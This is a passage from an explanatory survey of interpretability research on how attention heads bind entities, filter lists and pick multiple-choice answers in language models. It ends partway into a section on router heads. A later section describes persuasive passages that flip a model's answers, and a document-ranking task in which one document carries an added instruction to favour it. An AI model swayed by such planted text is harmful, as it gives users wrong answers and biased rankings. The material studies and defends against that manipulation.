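One of their examples lists four objects in four boxes, and the table sets it beside a second prompt with a different arrangement:

| Pair | Original prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bottle in box C | Bottle in box Q |
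| 2 | Pen in box A | Ball in box A |
| 3 | Ball in box Q | Pen in box C |
| 4 | Rock in box N | Rock in box N |
| Question | Where is the rock? | Where is the pen? |

In the original prompt, all three routes lead to box N, because it is the fourth box, it goes with the rock, and it is the box a pointer to N would lead to. The correct answer therefore doesn't show which route the model used.

To make the routes disagree, Gur-Arieh and colleagues copied the state at the last token from the second prompt into the original run, just before the model retrieves the answer. Each route then predicts a different box:

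| Route | Information in the copied state | Box in the original prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | Third pair | Q |
| Lexical | Pen | A |
| Reflexive | Pointer to C | C |

If the copied state had no effect, the answer would still be N.

#### When each route dominates

In Gemma 2 2B with 20 groups, the positional route almost completely determined the answer when it pointed to the first or last group, but it accounted for only about 20% of the answers when it pointed to the middle of the list. Many of the other answers came from groups near the indicated position, so the positional information seemed to be only approximate there.

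In the middle of the list, the other two routes helped to identify the right group. Their importance depended on the order of the words within each group:

| Place of the answer within its group | Main route besides position |
|---|---|
| First | Reflexive |
| Middle | Lexical and reflexive |
| Last | Lexical |

This follows from information moving only forwards. A box label comes after its object, so the state at the label can record which object the box holds, and a head can search for it. In the kite example, where the owner comes first, the reflexive route gives the first "kite" a pointer to "Omar". This pointer moves to the second "kite" and then to the word "to", where a head uses it to find "Omar".

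Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested this extra step with attention knockout in Gemma 2 2B, which normally answered 98% of the questions correctly. For questions whose answer came first in its group, accuracy fell to 6% when they stopped the queried word from attending to its earlier occurrence and the token after that occurrence in layers 8 to 12. When the lexical route was available, accuracy stayed at 90% even when they stopped the queried word from attending to any of the listed entities in any layer.

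Another knockout showed that the binding information mostly reaches the end of the prompt through the queried word. When the last token could not attend to that word in layers 11 to 16, accuracy fell from 98% to 37%. Also blocking its attention to the token after that word reduced accuracy to 8%.

The reflexive pointer is hard to distinguish from the answer, since both would give "C" in the box example. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore used second prompts whose answer did not appear in the original prompt. If the state copied from a second prompt contained its answer, the model should give that answer on the original prompt anyway. The model did not do so at first, but it did when they copied the state from one layer later. The earlier state must have held a pointer, which works only if the prompt contains the token it points to.

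#### How well the three routes predict the answer

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the routes in a simple formula for the score of group $i$:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\!\left(i\mid i_P,\sigma(i_P)^2\right) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_R\}$$

The positional, lexical and reflexive routes point to groups $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ respectively. The positional term is a bell curve centred on $i_P$, and its width $\sigma$ depends on the place in the list. The lexical term raises only the score of $i_L$, and the reflexive term raises only the score of $i_R$. The researchers fitted the weights and the width to the model's behaviour.

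Using invented numbers, suppose that in the box example the positional route adds 2 to Q's score and 1 to the scores of its neighbours, A and N. The lexical route adds 2 to A's score, and the reflexive route adds 1 to C's. Box A then has a total score of 3 and a probability of 61%, compared with 22% for Q and 8% each for C and N. Although the positional route points to Q, it also raises A's score because A is next to Q.

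The fitted formula predicted Gemma 2 2B's probabilities well on a task about musicians with 20 groups of three entities. The similarity between the predicted and real probabilities averaged 0.95, where 1 means they are identical. A model in which the positional route always selects exactly one group scored 0.44, lower than the 0.50 for assigning every group the same probability.

The 0.95, which the paper's abstract describes as "95% agreement", comes from comparing probabilities averaged over 150 interventions for each combination of positions. It is not the share of individual answers that the formula predicts. The score of 0.44 understates how well the positional route predicts answers, because the measure heavily penalises a prediction that leaves no room for uncertainty. When the prediction was spread over a bell curve instead of placed on a single group, the positional route alone scored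 between 0.69 and 0.84, depending on the answer's place in its group.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the general pattern in nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Varying the wording of the prompts made little difference, but the prompts were still lists, and ordinary text rarely presents facts so regularly.

#### Longer texts

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also inserted filler sentences between the groups. The mixture of routes stayed much the same at first, but as they added more filler, the lexical route weakened and the positional route became less precise. With 10,000 tokens of filler, positional information had almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except the first group. The researchers suggest this might help explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

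The number of groups matters separately from the length of the text. When the researchers padded shorter lists to the length of a 20-group list, the results changed little.

### Order and identity in queries and keys

Patching the last token shows what information has arrived there, but not whether attention heads use it to choose a box. Lee and colleagues used contrastive covariance to look for information about order and identity in the queries and keys of individual heads. They ran 3,000 prompts, each with nine object–box pairs, through Llama 3.1-8B Instruct and selected nine heads that attended to the correct box at least 30% of the time.

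To find the order subspace, they compared the key of the box at the queried object's place in the list with the keys of the other boxes. Every prompt asked about the same object, but its place varied. To find the lexical subspace, they compared prompts that differed only in the queried object. For example, "pen" replaced "jam" in both the list and the question, but the box and its place stayed the same, so order could not explain any difference between the keys.

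| Subspace | Usual number of dimensions |
|---|---|
| Order | 2 or 3 |
| Lexical | 9 or 10 |

These numbers levelled off once the prompts contained enough objects. The positional route is imprecise in long lists, perhaps partly because nine or more places have to share the two or three dimensions of the order subspace. Merullo and colleagues saw similar crowding in GPT-2 small, but Lee and colleagues did not test whether this crowding causes the mistakes.

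They did test whether the heads use the two subspaces. In 1,000 new prompts, they exchanged parts of the correct box's key with the same parts of another box's key:

| Part of the keys exchanged | Attention that moved to the other box |
|---|---|
| Order only | Some |
| Lexical only | Some |
| Both | Most |
| Random subspaces of the same sizes | Almost none |

The researchers found the order subspace using different objects from those queried in these prompts, so the result does not depend on one particular word. The exchange left the values unchanged, so it altered only which box the head read from. These heads therefore use tags to select between similar sources, which is closer to routing than the comparison of a banana with a colour is. However, Lee and colleagues measured the heads' attention, not the model's final answers, and they did not look for a reflexive subspace.

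They also broke down the attention scores of one head in a single prompt. The lexical subspace accounted for most of the explained part of the scores, though this may be because it has more dimensions. In places, the order and lexical subspaces favoured different wrong boxes. Such mistakes can be invisible in the attention weights because softmax makes small differences in weak scores hard to see.

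### When the facts change

In the experiments so far, each object stays in its box. In a story, someone might instead move the ball from box Q to box C, and the model then has to answer from the new binding. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) uses causal interventions to find how Gemma and Llama models do this. A small circuit of attention heads carries the updated binding forward and uses it to retrieve the attribute when the model is asked about the entity.

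In the Gemma models, the binding information was clear in both the queries and the keys of these heads, whereas in the Llama models it was mainly in the keys. Lee and colleagues found order and identity in both the queries and the keys in Llama 3.1-8B Instruct, but the lists in their task never changed, so the difference between the model families may be specific to updated facts. Until someone compares the two tasks in the same heads, it is risky to assume that a result about queries in one model family applies to another.

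*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) also found a subspace for bindings in texts that state several relations between entities. The subspace kept its overall structure when the researchers shuffled or removed parts of the text, and steering within it still changed the model's answers. The paper proposes using the subspace to monitor what a model has inferred. In one example, the text implies that the CEO is a woman through the country she lives in, and the subspace can help show whether the model has linked "CEO" with "female" or relied on a stereotype.

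*Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) reports that the late attention layers can copy an entity's name without help from other layers, but only if they attend to the words around it. Those words might contain information from which the model can recover the name, or they might affect how much the last token attends to the name itself.

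## How heads pick out the item that meets a condition

A question can identify an item in a list by a condition instead of by name. Suppose a text lists a bus, a peach, a scooter, a phone and a pen, then asks for the fruit. The list doesn't contain the word "fruit", and the text doesn't pair that word with any item, so the model has to compare the condition with what each item means.

*LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) describes attention heads in Llama-70B that do much of this selection. At the last token of such a prompt, the colon after "Answer", these heads attend mainly to the peach. The researchers call them filter heads, after the "filter" function in programming, which takes a list and a condition and returns the items that satisfy the condition.

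### Moving a condition to another list

If filter heads work by matching, the condition should be in the query at the last token, and the meaning of each item should be in its key. Sen Sharma and colleagues tested this by patching only the query:

1. They ran a source prompt that asked for the fruit in one list and recorded a head's query at the last token.
2. They ran a destination prompt that asked for the vehicle in a different list, which also contained a fruit. The head attended to the vehicle.
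3. They ran the destination prompt again with the source query in place of the head's own.

In the third run, the head attended to the fruit in the second list. The two lists had no items in common, so the query must have carried the condition and not just a match for one word.

Patching a single head was often too weak to change the model's answer, because the other filter heads were still looking for a vehicle and backup heads could compensate. The researchers therefore searched for a set of heads to patch together. They gave each head $h$ a mask $m_h$, which is 1 if the head receives the source query and 0 if it keeps its own:

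$$q_h \leftarrow m_h\,q_h^{\text{source}} + (1-m_h)\,q_h^{\text{destination}}$$

They then trained the masks to minimise

$$-\,\ell_{\text{target}} + \bar{\ell}_{\text{others}} + \lambda\sum_h m_h$$

Here $\ell_{\text{target}}$ is the model's output score for the item that meets the source condition, and $\bar{\ell}_{\text{others}}$ is the average score of the other items in the destination list. The last term penalises every additional head. The best setting of $\lambda$ selected 79 heads, less than 2% of the total, mostly in the middle layers. Although the search took no account of where heads attend, the selected heads as a group attended to the items that met the condition.

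### How often the model follows the new condition

Sen Sharma and colleagues patched the selected heads in new prompts and measured how often the model ranked the target above every other item in the destination list. They call this fraction the causality score. The target was never the correct answer to either prompt, so the model could not succeed by repeating one of those answers.

The researchers selected the heads using only questions about object categories, then tested them on other conditions:

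| Condition | Example | Causality score |
|---|---|---|
| Object category | The fruit | 0.863 |
| Profession | The actor | 0.836 |
| Country of a landmark | The landmark in Peru | 0.576 |
| Nationality | The person from China | 0.504 |
| Rhyme | The word that rhymes with "glue" | 0.041 |

For object categories, the score was still about 0.8 when the list contained seven wrong items. The model must find rhymes by some other means, because the score for rhymes was low even though the researchers used only prompts that the model answered correctly.

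The middling scores for landmarks and nationalities may reflect what the keys contain. A filter head can match on a person's nationality only if earlier layers have already added that information to the residual stream at the name. Placing an instruction to recall nationalities before the list raised the nationality score from 0.504 to 0.625, and a similar instruction about landmarks raised that score from 0.576 to 0.670. Because the instruction comes first, the name tokens can attend to it.

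The query also carries some information about order. In some of the failures, the model output the item that held the same place in its list as the answer did in the source prompt's list. Moving the source answer to different places in its list and averaging the resulting queries reduced this effect and raised the scores by 7 to 10 points. The figures in the table include this correction.

Filter heads also appear in smaller models. For object categories, the score was 0.824 in Gemma-27B, 0.856 in Gemma-9B and 0.826 in Llama-8B, though the heads in Gemma-9B and Llama-8B transferred less well between tasks.

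### What the queries and keys contain

The query does not depend on a particular answer. Sen Sharma and colleagues tested this with source prompts whose lists contained no item of the requested type, and the score was still 0.80. They ran this test because the query could have held the source prompt's answer instead of its condition. If the answer was "plum", a query for "plum" might match "apple" better than "watch", and the head would seem to select for fruit.

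Queries for two conditions can also be added, which adds the scores they give each item. Suppose a fruit query gives "apple" a score of 4, a vehicle query gives "bus" a score of 4, and all other scores are 0. The summed query gives both items a score of 4, as a search for "fruit or vehicle" should. In the experiment, each list had only one eligible item, and patching the sum of two queries made the model choose it 65% of the time. An item that met both conditions would presumably score higher than one that met only one, whereas a strict "or" would treat them equally.

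To test the keys, the researchers patched in the source query and also swapped the keys of the target and an unrelated item. The model then answered with the unrelated item in 78% of cases. The head evidently chose a position by its key and then read whatever was there.

What filter heads write is less clear. Researchers patched the heads' outputs from one prompt into another that listed the same items in a different order. This raised the scores of both the first prompt's answer and the item in the second prompt that held the same position as that answer had in the first. The heads may therefore write both an item and its position. But some filter heads are in later layers than others, so an early head's output might also carry the condition for a later head to apply.

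#### A direction for each category

Lee and colleagues looked for the categories in the queries and keys of individual heads. They ran about 2,000 list prompts through Llama 3.1-8B Instruct and chose the three heads whose attention was most concentrated on the items in the requested category. For each category, they contrasted the keys of matching items with those of non-matching items.

Fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries each needed only one dimension. The experimental design makes this result likely, however. All the queries in the fruit comparison ask for fruit, so they should be similar. If $\bar q$ is their average and the individual differences are unrelated to the keys, the contrast reduces to

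$$\Delta C \approx \bar q\,(\bar k_+ - \bar k_-)^{\top}$$

where $\bar k_+$ and $\bar k_-$ are the average keys of matching and non-matching items. This matrix has one query direction and one key direction however complicated the category is. The result shows that a single direction separates fruits from other items on average, but not that the head uses only one.

The five directions form a small subspace in which keys cluster by category and the queries for a category line up with its keys. When Lee and colleagues swapped this part of the key between a requested item and an item from another category, far more attention moved than when they swapped a random five-dimensional subspace. Some attention stayed on the requested item, so these heads must also match on something outside the five directions.

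### Other formats, languages and tasks

A query taken from one prompt usually works in another that looks quite different. In Gemma-27B, Sen Sharma and colleagues moved queries between English, Spanish, French, Hindi and Thai. All the scores were between 0.76 and 0.85, and moving a query to another language was about as effective as using it within the same one. Switching between a list on one line and a bulleted list also made little difference.

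The researchers then tested six tasks that begin with the same kind of search but need different answers. To see whether Llama-70B depends on the filter heads, they stopped those heads from attending from the last token to anything except the start marker:

| Task | Heads blocked | Accuracy | Accuracy with random heads blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the matching item | 79 | 22.5% | 99.6% |
| Give its multiple-choice label | 45 | 0.4% | 100% |
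| Name the first match | 81 | 13.1% | 97.3% |
| Name the last match | 145 | 9.2% | 99.4% |
| Count the matches | 64 | 89.8% | 99.2% |
| Say whether there is a match | 21 | 98.6% | 99.2% |

The researchers used only prompts that the model had answered correctly, so accuracy was 100% before they blocked any heads. The first four tasks clearly depend on filter heads. An accuracy of 0.4% is well below chance, which suggests that blocking the heads also disrupted some other part of choosing a label.

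Heads selected for one of the first four tasks mostly worked on the others too, with scores of at least 0.70, except for those selected on multiple choice. Heads for counting partly worked on the selection tasks, but heads for selection did not work on counting. Counting probably uses filtering along with other components that the researchers haven't identified. The model seems not to use filter heads at all when the task is to determine whether a match exists.

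Queries for the first or last match transferred poorly to other tasks. They may combine the condition with the instruction to choose the first or last item, in which case transferring the query transfers both.

A model can also apply a condition without selecting an item from a list. *Test, then Route* (2026) studies how models follow conditional rules given in the prompt. In its patching experiments, the same heads carried both the rule's mapping and its outcome, and no separate group of routing heads appeared.

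### When the question comes first

All these experiments place the question after the list. Sen Sharma and colleagues also tried putting it before the list, and query patching then had much less effect. The table gives the causality scores for Gemma-27B:

| Question in the source prompt | Destination: question after list | Destination: question before list |
|---|---|---|
| After the list | 0.824 | 0.412 |
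| Before the list | 0.190 | 0.055 |

The models answer about 99% of these questions correctly in either order, so they must have another way to find the item. If "fruit" comes before the list, the model can check each item as it reads and record at "peach" that it matches. At the last token, the model then only has to find the marked item. If "fruit" comes after the list, the model can't do this, because "peach" can't attend to later words.

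Programmers call the first strategy eager evaluation and the second lazy evaluation. The difference also determines how a change in the question affects the answer. When the question comes last, changing "fruit" to "vehicle" acts through the query and doesn't change the items' residual streams. When the question comes first, the same change can alter every item's keys and values before the last token attends to them.

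To test for the marks, the researchers replaced the residual stream at each item in the prompt with one from a neutral text that mentioned the same word. This kept the item's meaning but removed any mark. In Llama-70B, accuracy fell to 46% when the question came first and stayed at 96% when it came last.

The researchers then planted a mark on an item that the question had not asked for. Suppose the list contains a peach, a bus, a drum and a pen, and the question, which comes before the list, asks for the vehicle. The researchers would replace the state of "drum" with its state from a run that asked for a musical instrument, and the states of the other items with their states from runs in which they were wrong answers. Only the drum then carries a mark. They would also replace the last two tokens' states at one layer with those from a run that asked for the fruit.

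Patching an early or middle layer made the model choose the drum, although the drum was not the answer to either the original question or the patched one. This is strong evidence for the marks, because only the copied item states would lead the model to the drum. Patching a late layer instead transferred the finished answer, "peach".

Planting a mark had almost no effect when the question came last, but this result adds little evidence. An item's state can't depend on a later question, so the states the researchers copied were essentially the same as those they replaced.

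A model can use both strategies together. In Llama-70B, queries from prompts with the question first still scored 0.398 when moved to prompts with the question last. These queries therefore contained some information about the condition, even though the model normally relied more on the marks.

### "Correct answer" features in multiple choice

Multiple-choice questions usually put the question before the options, so a model can mark the right option as it processes them. Kamath and colleagues found what looks like such a mark in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked the model what year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, and it answered "B".

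In the heads that carry information from option B to the answer, the key contained a "correct answer" feature. This feature raised the attention score in two ways. It matched the bias on the query side, so the heads tend to attend to correct answers in any text. It also matched a query feature that is active when the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question, which strengthens this tendency.

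The researchers tested this by steering the "correct answer" feature on the key side, over the tokens from the start of each option's content to the start of the next option's. Weakening the feature at option B and adding it at A or C changed the model's answer. Features for 1945 and for the end of the war help activate the "correct answer" feature at option B, but it is unclear how because of the SAE errors in this trace.

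*Listening to the Wise Few* (2024) looks for heads that select an option in other models. It mostly uses the keys at the newline after each option, which is the first token that can attend to both the label and the whole option.

### From the right option to its letter

Knowing that 1945 is correct is not the same as knowing that its letter is B. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, compared three sizes of Chinchilla, a model from Google DeepMind, on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects. They scored each model by the letter it preferred and, separately, by the answer text it preferred:

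| Parameters | Accuracy by letter | Accuracy by text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

Guessing among four options gives 25% accuracy. The 7-billion-parameter model did slightly better than guessing when scored on the answer's text, but not when scored on its letter. It also failed a test that required no factual knowledge, only giving the letter labeling a given word, so at least part of the difficulty was connecting an answer with its letter.

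In the largest model, Lieberum and colleagues found 32 heads and 13 MLP layers that accounted for 80% of the positive direct effect on the correct letter's score. Some of these heads, called correct letter heads, attend from the last token to the correct letter and copy it.

A correct letter head cannot find a "correct answer" mark for option B at the letter "B", because the letter comes before the option's text. At most, the letter's position can hold information about earlier options. Lieberum and colleagues proposed that other heads, called content gatherers, first attend to the content of the correct answer and write information about it at the last token. The correct letter heads' queries then include this information, an example of query composition. The evidence for the content gatherers' step is preliminary. The decision heads in *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) also attend mainly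 to the content of an option, so they are closer to content gatherers than to correct letter heads.

To see how the correct letter heads match, Lieberum and colleagues split each query and key into its average over many prompts and its deviation from that average:

$$q\cdot k = \bar q\cdot\bar k + \delta_q\cdot\bar k + \bar q\cdot\delta_k + \delta_q\cdot\delta_k$$

Only the last term distinguished the right letter from the others. The first two terms are the same for every letter in a prompt. The third would have been large for the right letter if the heads had a constant bias toward correct answers, like the one in Haiku. The importance of the last term makes sense if the letters' keys stay much the same whichever answer is right, because the information about which letter to find must then come from the query.

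The researchers could reduce the queries and keys to three dimensions without weakening the heads' effect. The keys for A, B, C and D formed the corners of a tetrahedron, and the query for each answer pointed towards the key for its letter. Any four points span at most three dimensions once their average is subtracted, so the result partly reflects the fact that there were four options.

The subspace could represent a place in the list, such as "second option", or the letter itself. When Lieberum and colleagues replaced the labels with random capital letters, its three dimensions still accounted for a third to a half of the improvement in the model's predictions. They concluded that the subspace represents both to some extent. Chinchilla did badly with number labels even before any intervention, so we can learn little about the heads from those tests.

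#### When the choice appears

Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (*Answer, Assemble, Ace*, 2024) found a similar sequence in smaller open models. One of their multiple-choice tasks states a fact, such as that corn is yellow, and then asks for corn's colour, so the model only has to find the right letter. They made a second version of the prompt with the correct colour at a different letter, then patched the last token's state from the second version into the first, one layer at a time.

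In Olmo 0724 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers, patching any layer before 24 did not change which letter the model chose. Patching layer 24 changed the choice to the letter from the second version, mainly through attention, and the later layers did not change it back. A small number of heads then raised that letter's score, most of all in layers 26 and 29, so the model selected an option slightly before that option's letter became its clear prediction.

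With unusual labels such as Q, Z, R and X, this Olmo model and Qwen 2.5 1.5B sometimes gave high scores to A, B, C and D first, and switched to the labels in the prompt only in late layers. That would fit a process in which the model first selects a place in the list and starts from the usual letter for that place. It also fits the partial preference for particular letters in Chinchilla. But Wiegreffe and colleagues patched whole layers, so the test does not show whether their models contain correct letter heads.

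### The same head in ordinary text

Multiple-choice questions are a small part of most text, so a model is unlikely to have a head that handles only them. Luger and colleagues examined the activity of one of the answer-selection heads from the World War II example across a broad sample of text. None of the examples with the strongest activity were multiple-choice questions.

The head seemed to help the model repeat earlier text by finding what the model was about to mention. For example, in a text with two speakers or one that defines a function for classifying sentiment, a key feature marked some content as relevant, and a query feature indicated that the model was about to produce content of that kind. In every example examined, the OV circuit copied the information stored at the attended token. A head that selects and copies marked content comes close to being a router, but other components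 have already determined which content is marked.

The examples look alike but use different features. For instance, the query feature for multiple choice is never active with the key feature for sentiment, so the head might have one general behaviour or many separate ones that follow the same pattern. This head's queries, keys and outputs formed one continuous cloud, unlike the line-width head, whose three behaviours formed distinct clusters.

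Luger and colleagues then multiplied the "correct answer" feature by the head's key matrix and looked for other features that the matrix mapped to a similar direction. The closest ones also marked relevant content, but in other kinds of text. These features are nearly at right angles in the residual stream, so the key matrix gives similar directions to properties that the rest of the model represents separately. The query matrix does the same for features on the query side.

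As a side effect, a query for a multiple-choice answer may also partly match other relevant marks. If so, the head would find the right content most reliably in texts with few competing marks, but the researchers did not test this.

Their best guess is that the head has a single behaviour, but they are not fully convinced. They examined only a handful of examples, and their description is too loose to predict where the head will attend in a new text. A more precise description would let them check every example in the sample for exceptions.

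## Whether an effect comes from redirected attention or from altered content

When a changed feature alters what a head writes at "to", the head may have attended to a different token or read different content from the same one. Replacing the head's whole output cannot distinguish these cases because it changes the attention weights and the values together, so researchers change only the weights or only the values.

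### Exchanging weights or values

Take two runs whose tokens line up, and one head at one reading position. Let $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ be its attention weights in runs 1 and 2, and $V_1$ and $V_2$ the values. Leaving out $W_O$, the head's output in run 2 can take four forms:

| Intervention on run 2 | Output |
|---|---|
| None | $\alpha_2 V_2$ |
| Attention-only patch | $\alpha_1 V_2$ |
| Value-only patch | $\alpha_2 V_1$ |
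| Output patch | $\alpha_1 V_1$ |

Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, designed a test in which an attention-only patch and an output patch should give different answers. They used Ouro-2.6B, a language model that passes its internal state through the same layers several times. The text describes a letter passing from person to person, and the model must identify who holds it after a given number of transfers.

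In run 1, the letter reaches C, who passes it to D, so the answer is D. In run 2, C would pass the letter to E, but the question is about a different chain, which ends at B. If the attention weights from run 1 direct the heads to C's transfer, patching only those weights into run 2 should change its answer from B to E. Patching in the heads' outputs from run 1 should change it to D. Wu and colleagues patched 16 heads in 256 such pairs of runs. The attention-only patch produced E in 71.1% of them, and the output patch produced D in 93.8%. Since E is not the correct answer in either run, it is good evidence that the heads combined the attention from run 1 with the content of run 2.

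Freezing the attention weights instead measures how much of an effect survives without redirected attention. The two tests can give different estimates of attention's share. In the earlier example with three sources, an attention-only patch reproduces 55% of the combined effect, while a freeze removes 84% of it. The difference is the part of the effect that requires both redirected attention and altered content, which a freeze removes but an attention-only patch doesn't produce.

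The result also depends on which head the researcher tests. In key composition, the researcher would find altered content when testing the earlier head and redirected attention when testing the later one, although both are part of the same effect.

### How persuasion redirects attention

*How LLMs Are Persuaded* traces an effect of this kind in four open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. The researchers asked factual questions with four answer options. The persuasive prompt included a passage arguing for a wrong option, and the clean prompt had a neutral sentence in place of that passage. For the patching experiments, they kept only cases in which the passage switched the model's answer from the right option to the one the passage argued for.

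They then replaced the output of one head or MLP layer at a time with its output from the clean run. Most replacements barely changed the probability of the right answer. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, head 24 in layer 17 had the largest effect. The researchers call the few heads with large effects decision heads.

Restoring this head's whole output raised the probability of the right answer by 47.28 percentage points on average. Restoring only its attention weights raised it by 42.10 points, or 89% as much. The passage therefore affects this head mainly by changing where it attends.

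Attention-only patches had a clear effect in the other models too. The researchers also ran a second task, in which a model chooses the best of four web documents for a query, and one document contains an added instruction to favour it. The table shows how many points each attention-only patch restored to the probability of the original answer:

| Model | Layer and head | Factual questions | Choice of document |
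|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 17, 24 | 42 | 32 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 29, 11 | 57 | 23 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 18, 19 | 27 | 21 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 24, 29 | 20 | 13 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 24, 31 | 28 | 10 |

A low figure in the table does not necessarily mean that values mattered more. In Qwen 3 4B, for example, two heads both contribute to the effect, and each row shows the result of patching only one of them.

The decision heads copy information from the tokens they attend to, which comes close to the strict meaning of "router". Before the Llama head attends to the four options, their tokens already form separate clusters in the three directions that matter for its output. The head's OV circuit preserves these clusters. Applying it to an option's average token representation gives a vector with a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the head's actual output for that option. When persuasion succeeds, the output jumps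 from the cluster for the right option to the cluster for the wrong one, with little in between.

#### What attracts the decision heads

To find what determines the selection, the researchers approximated each decision head's QK circuit with one direction for queries and one for keys. In this approximation, a single number at each option's tokens, which they call the option-routing feature, determines which option receives the most attention. On new prompts, 64% to 83% of the top three tokens by approximate score were also in the top three by real score.

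They tested the feature by removing it from all the keys and then adding it back at the end of one option. They repeated this for each of the four options, so a model unaffected by the change would choose the targeted option 25% of the time. At a strength of eight standard deviations, Llama chose the targeted option in 56% of cases, Gemma in 76%, OLMo in 88% and Qwen in 90%.

Adding the feature to the values instead left the rate at 25% in all four models. The researchers had chosen the direction for its effect on keys, so this control doesn't rule out effects from other directions in the values. The experiment shows that the feature can control the choice, but eight standard deviations is far outside the normal range, so the result doesn't show how much the feature contributes in an ordinary run.

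#### Where the feature comes from

The option tokens come after the passage, so earlier heads can carry information from the passage to them. To look for these heads, the researchers replaced the name of the wrong answer in the passage with a general phrase. For example, "Christopher Columbus was a skilled navigator" became "A person was a skilled navigator". They kept the versions that restored the right answer, then patched attention outputs at the option tokens between the original and altered prompts. The largest effects generally came several layers before the decision heads.

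Two further tests connected these early layers to the decision heads' attention. In the first, the researchers applied an early patch but froze the decision heads' attention weights, which suppressed much of the change in the answer. In the second, they copied only the attention weights produced by the patch into an unpatched run, which reproduced much of the change. The two tests are better evidence together than either is alone, because the first shows that much of the effect requires the redirected attention and the second shows that this redirection is enough to cause much of it.

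Patching eight early heads together in Llama closed 72% of the gap between the two prompts when the patch introduced the persuasive name and 46% when it removed the name. The figures ranged from 12% to 66% in the other models, so these heads explain only part of the effect. About 40% of the heads' attention from the targeted option's text went to the passage. The name's tokens received 29% of that share, although they made up only 5.5% of the passage's tokens.

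The early heads therefore alter the content of the option tokens, which redirects the attention of the decision heads. This is another case of key composition, and neither "redirected attention" nor "altered content" alone describes the whole path.

As a final test, the researchers trained a small correction to the decision heads' keys. It raised accuracy on persuasive prompts by 12 to 41 points. On clean prompts, it preserved at least 95% of the answers to factual questions but only 68% to 82% of the document choices. The same training on random heads in the same layers had almost no effect. All of these results come from prompts with a fixed set of options, so it is unclear whether persuasion works the same way when a model writes its answer freely.

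### How values carry part of a word

In other cases, a head attends to the same place throughout and only the content changes. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, studied how a model assembles a word that it receives in pieces. Llama 2 7B normally represents "poor" as one token, but they could also feed it "po" followed by "or". The model then has to assemble the word at "or", using information from "po".

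They measured success by the cosine similarity between the residual stream at the last piece, in the second-to-last layer, and the residual stream for the one-token word. The similarity was 0.91 for "poor" but only 0.48 for "error", which they split into "err" and "or". Such a pair isolates what attention contributes, because the last piece is the same in both runs and only the piece before it differs.

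Busigin and Pinter copied activations at "or" from the successful run into the failed one and checked whether the result resembled "poor". Patching the attention output of the model's second layer closed 53% of the gap on average. Most of this came from three heads. Patching one alone closed 17% of the gap, and patching the other two together closed 7%. Patching all three closed 39%, more than the 24% sum of the separate effects.

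Nearly all of the effect came from the values at the first piece. Patching the queries, keys or attention weights made very little difference, so the heads attended to the same positions but carried different content from them.

The design makes redirected attention less likely, though. The reading token is the same in both runs, which keeps the queries similar, and the input contains only a start marker and the two pieces, so each head has few positions to attend to. In a long text with many similar words, the same heads might depend more on their attention weights.

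The values also carry less than the whole word. The three heads' output has an average cosine similarity of only 0.053 with the direction of the full word, and the MLP layer after them assembles much of the word. Busigin and Pinter showed this using pairs of words with the same first piece, such as "folder" and "food", which both begin with "fo". Patching the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, because the heads had already delivered the same information about "fo" in both runs. Patching the MLP output in the same layer closed 53%.

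The division of work between attention and the MLP layers also appeared in eleven other models. When a word had more than two pieces, the middle pieces could relay information. Heads like these move information between positions, but nothing in the evidence suggests that they choose between competing sources, so "router" is a poor name for them.

### Gate heads and router heads

The experiment of Zou and colleagues, in which a model reports which of ten positions they altered, involves both kinds of change. The model could also answer "none", and on some prompts this was correct:

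| Model | Right position, vector inserted | "None", no vector inserted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

Random guessing would be right 10% of the time. The researchers selected concepts that the models had located well in earlier trials, so these figures would be lower for concepts in general. On a sample of poorly located concepts, the models found the right position in 2% to 21% of trials.

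#### Reporting a change and reporting its position

Besides the router heads, which help determine which position the model reports, Zou and colleagues found "gate heads" in the middle layers, which affect whether it reports a position at all. They searched for groups of 32 heads (3% to 4% of each model's heads) whose outputs could together switch reports on or off.

Replacing the gate heads' outputs with those from an undisturbed run made the models miss many more changes. The rate of "none" answers rose from 38% to 82% in Qwen, from 25% to 61% in Llama and from 24% to 81% in Gemma. The reverse patch, which put outputs from an altered run into an undisturbed one, made all three models report positions more often.

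A crossed patch separated the two groups. The researchers started from an undisturbed run, took the gate heads' outputs from a run with the vector at one position, and took the router heads' outputs from a run with the vector at another. The model then reported:

| Model | The router heads' position | The gate heads' position |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 4B | 38.0% | 2.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.8% | 3.2% |
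| Gemma 3 12B | 40.1% | 4.9% |

In the remaining trials, the model answered "none" or named one of the other eight positions. In Llama, those eight made up about a third of all answers, so the two groups of heads leave many of its answers unexplained.

The router heads cannot produce a report reliably without the gate heads. When the gate heads had undisturbed outputs and the router heads had outputs from an altered run, the models still answered "none" in 54% to 76% of trials. But patching the router heads also changed how often the models reported a position, so the roles of the two groups are not fully separate.

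#### What the router heads read

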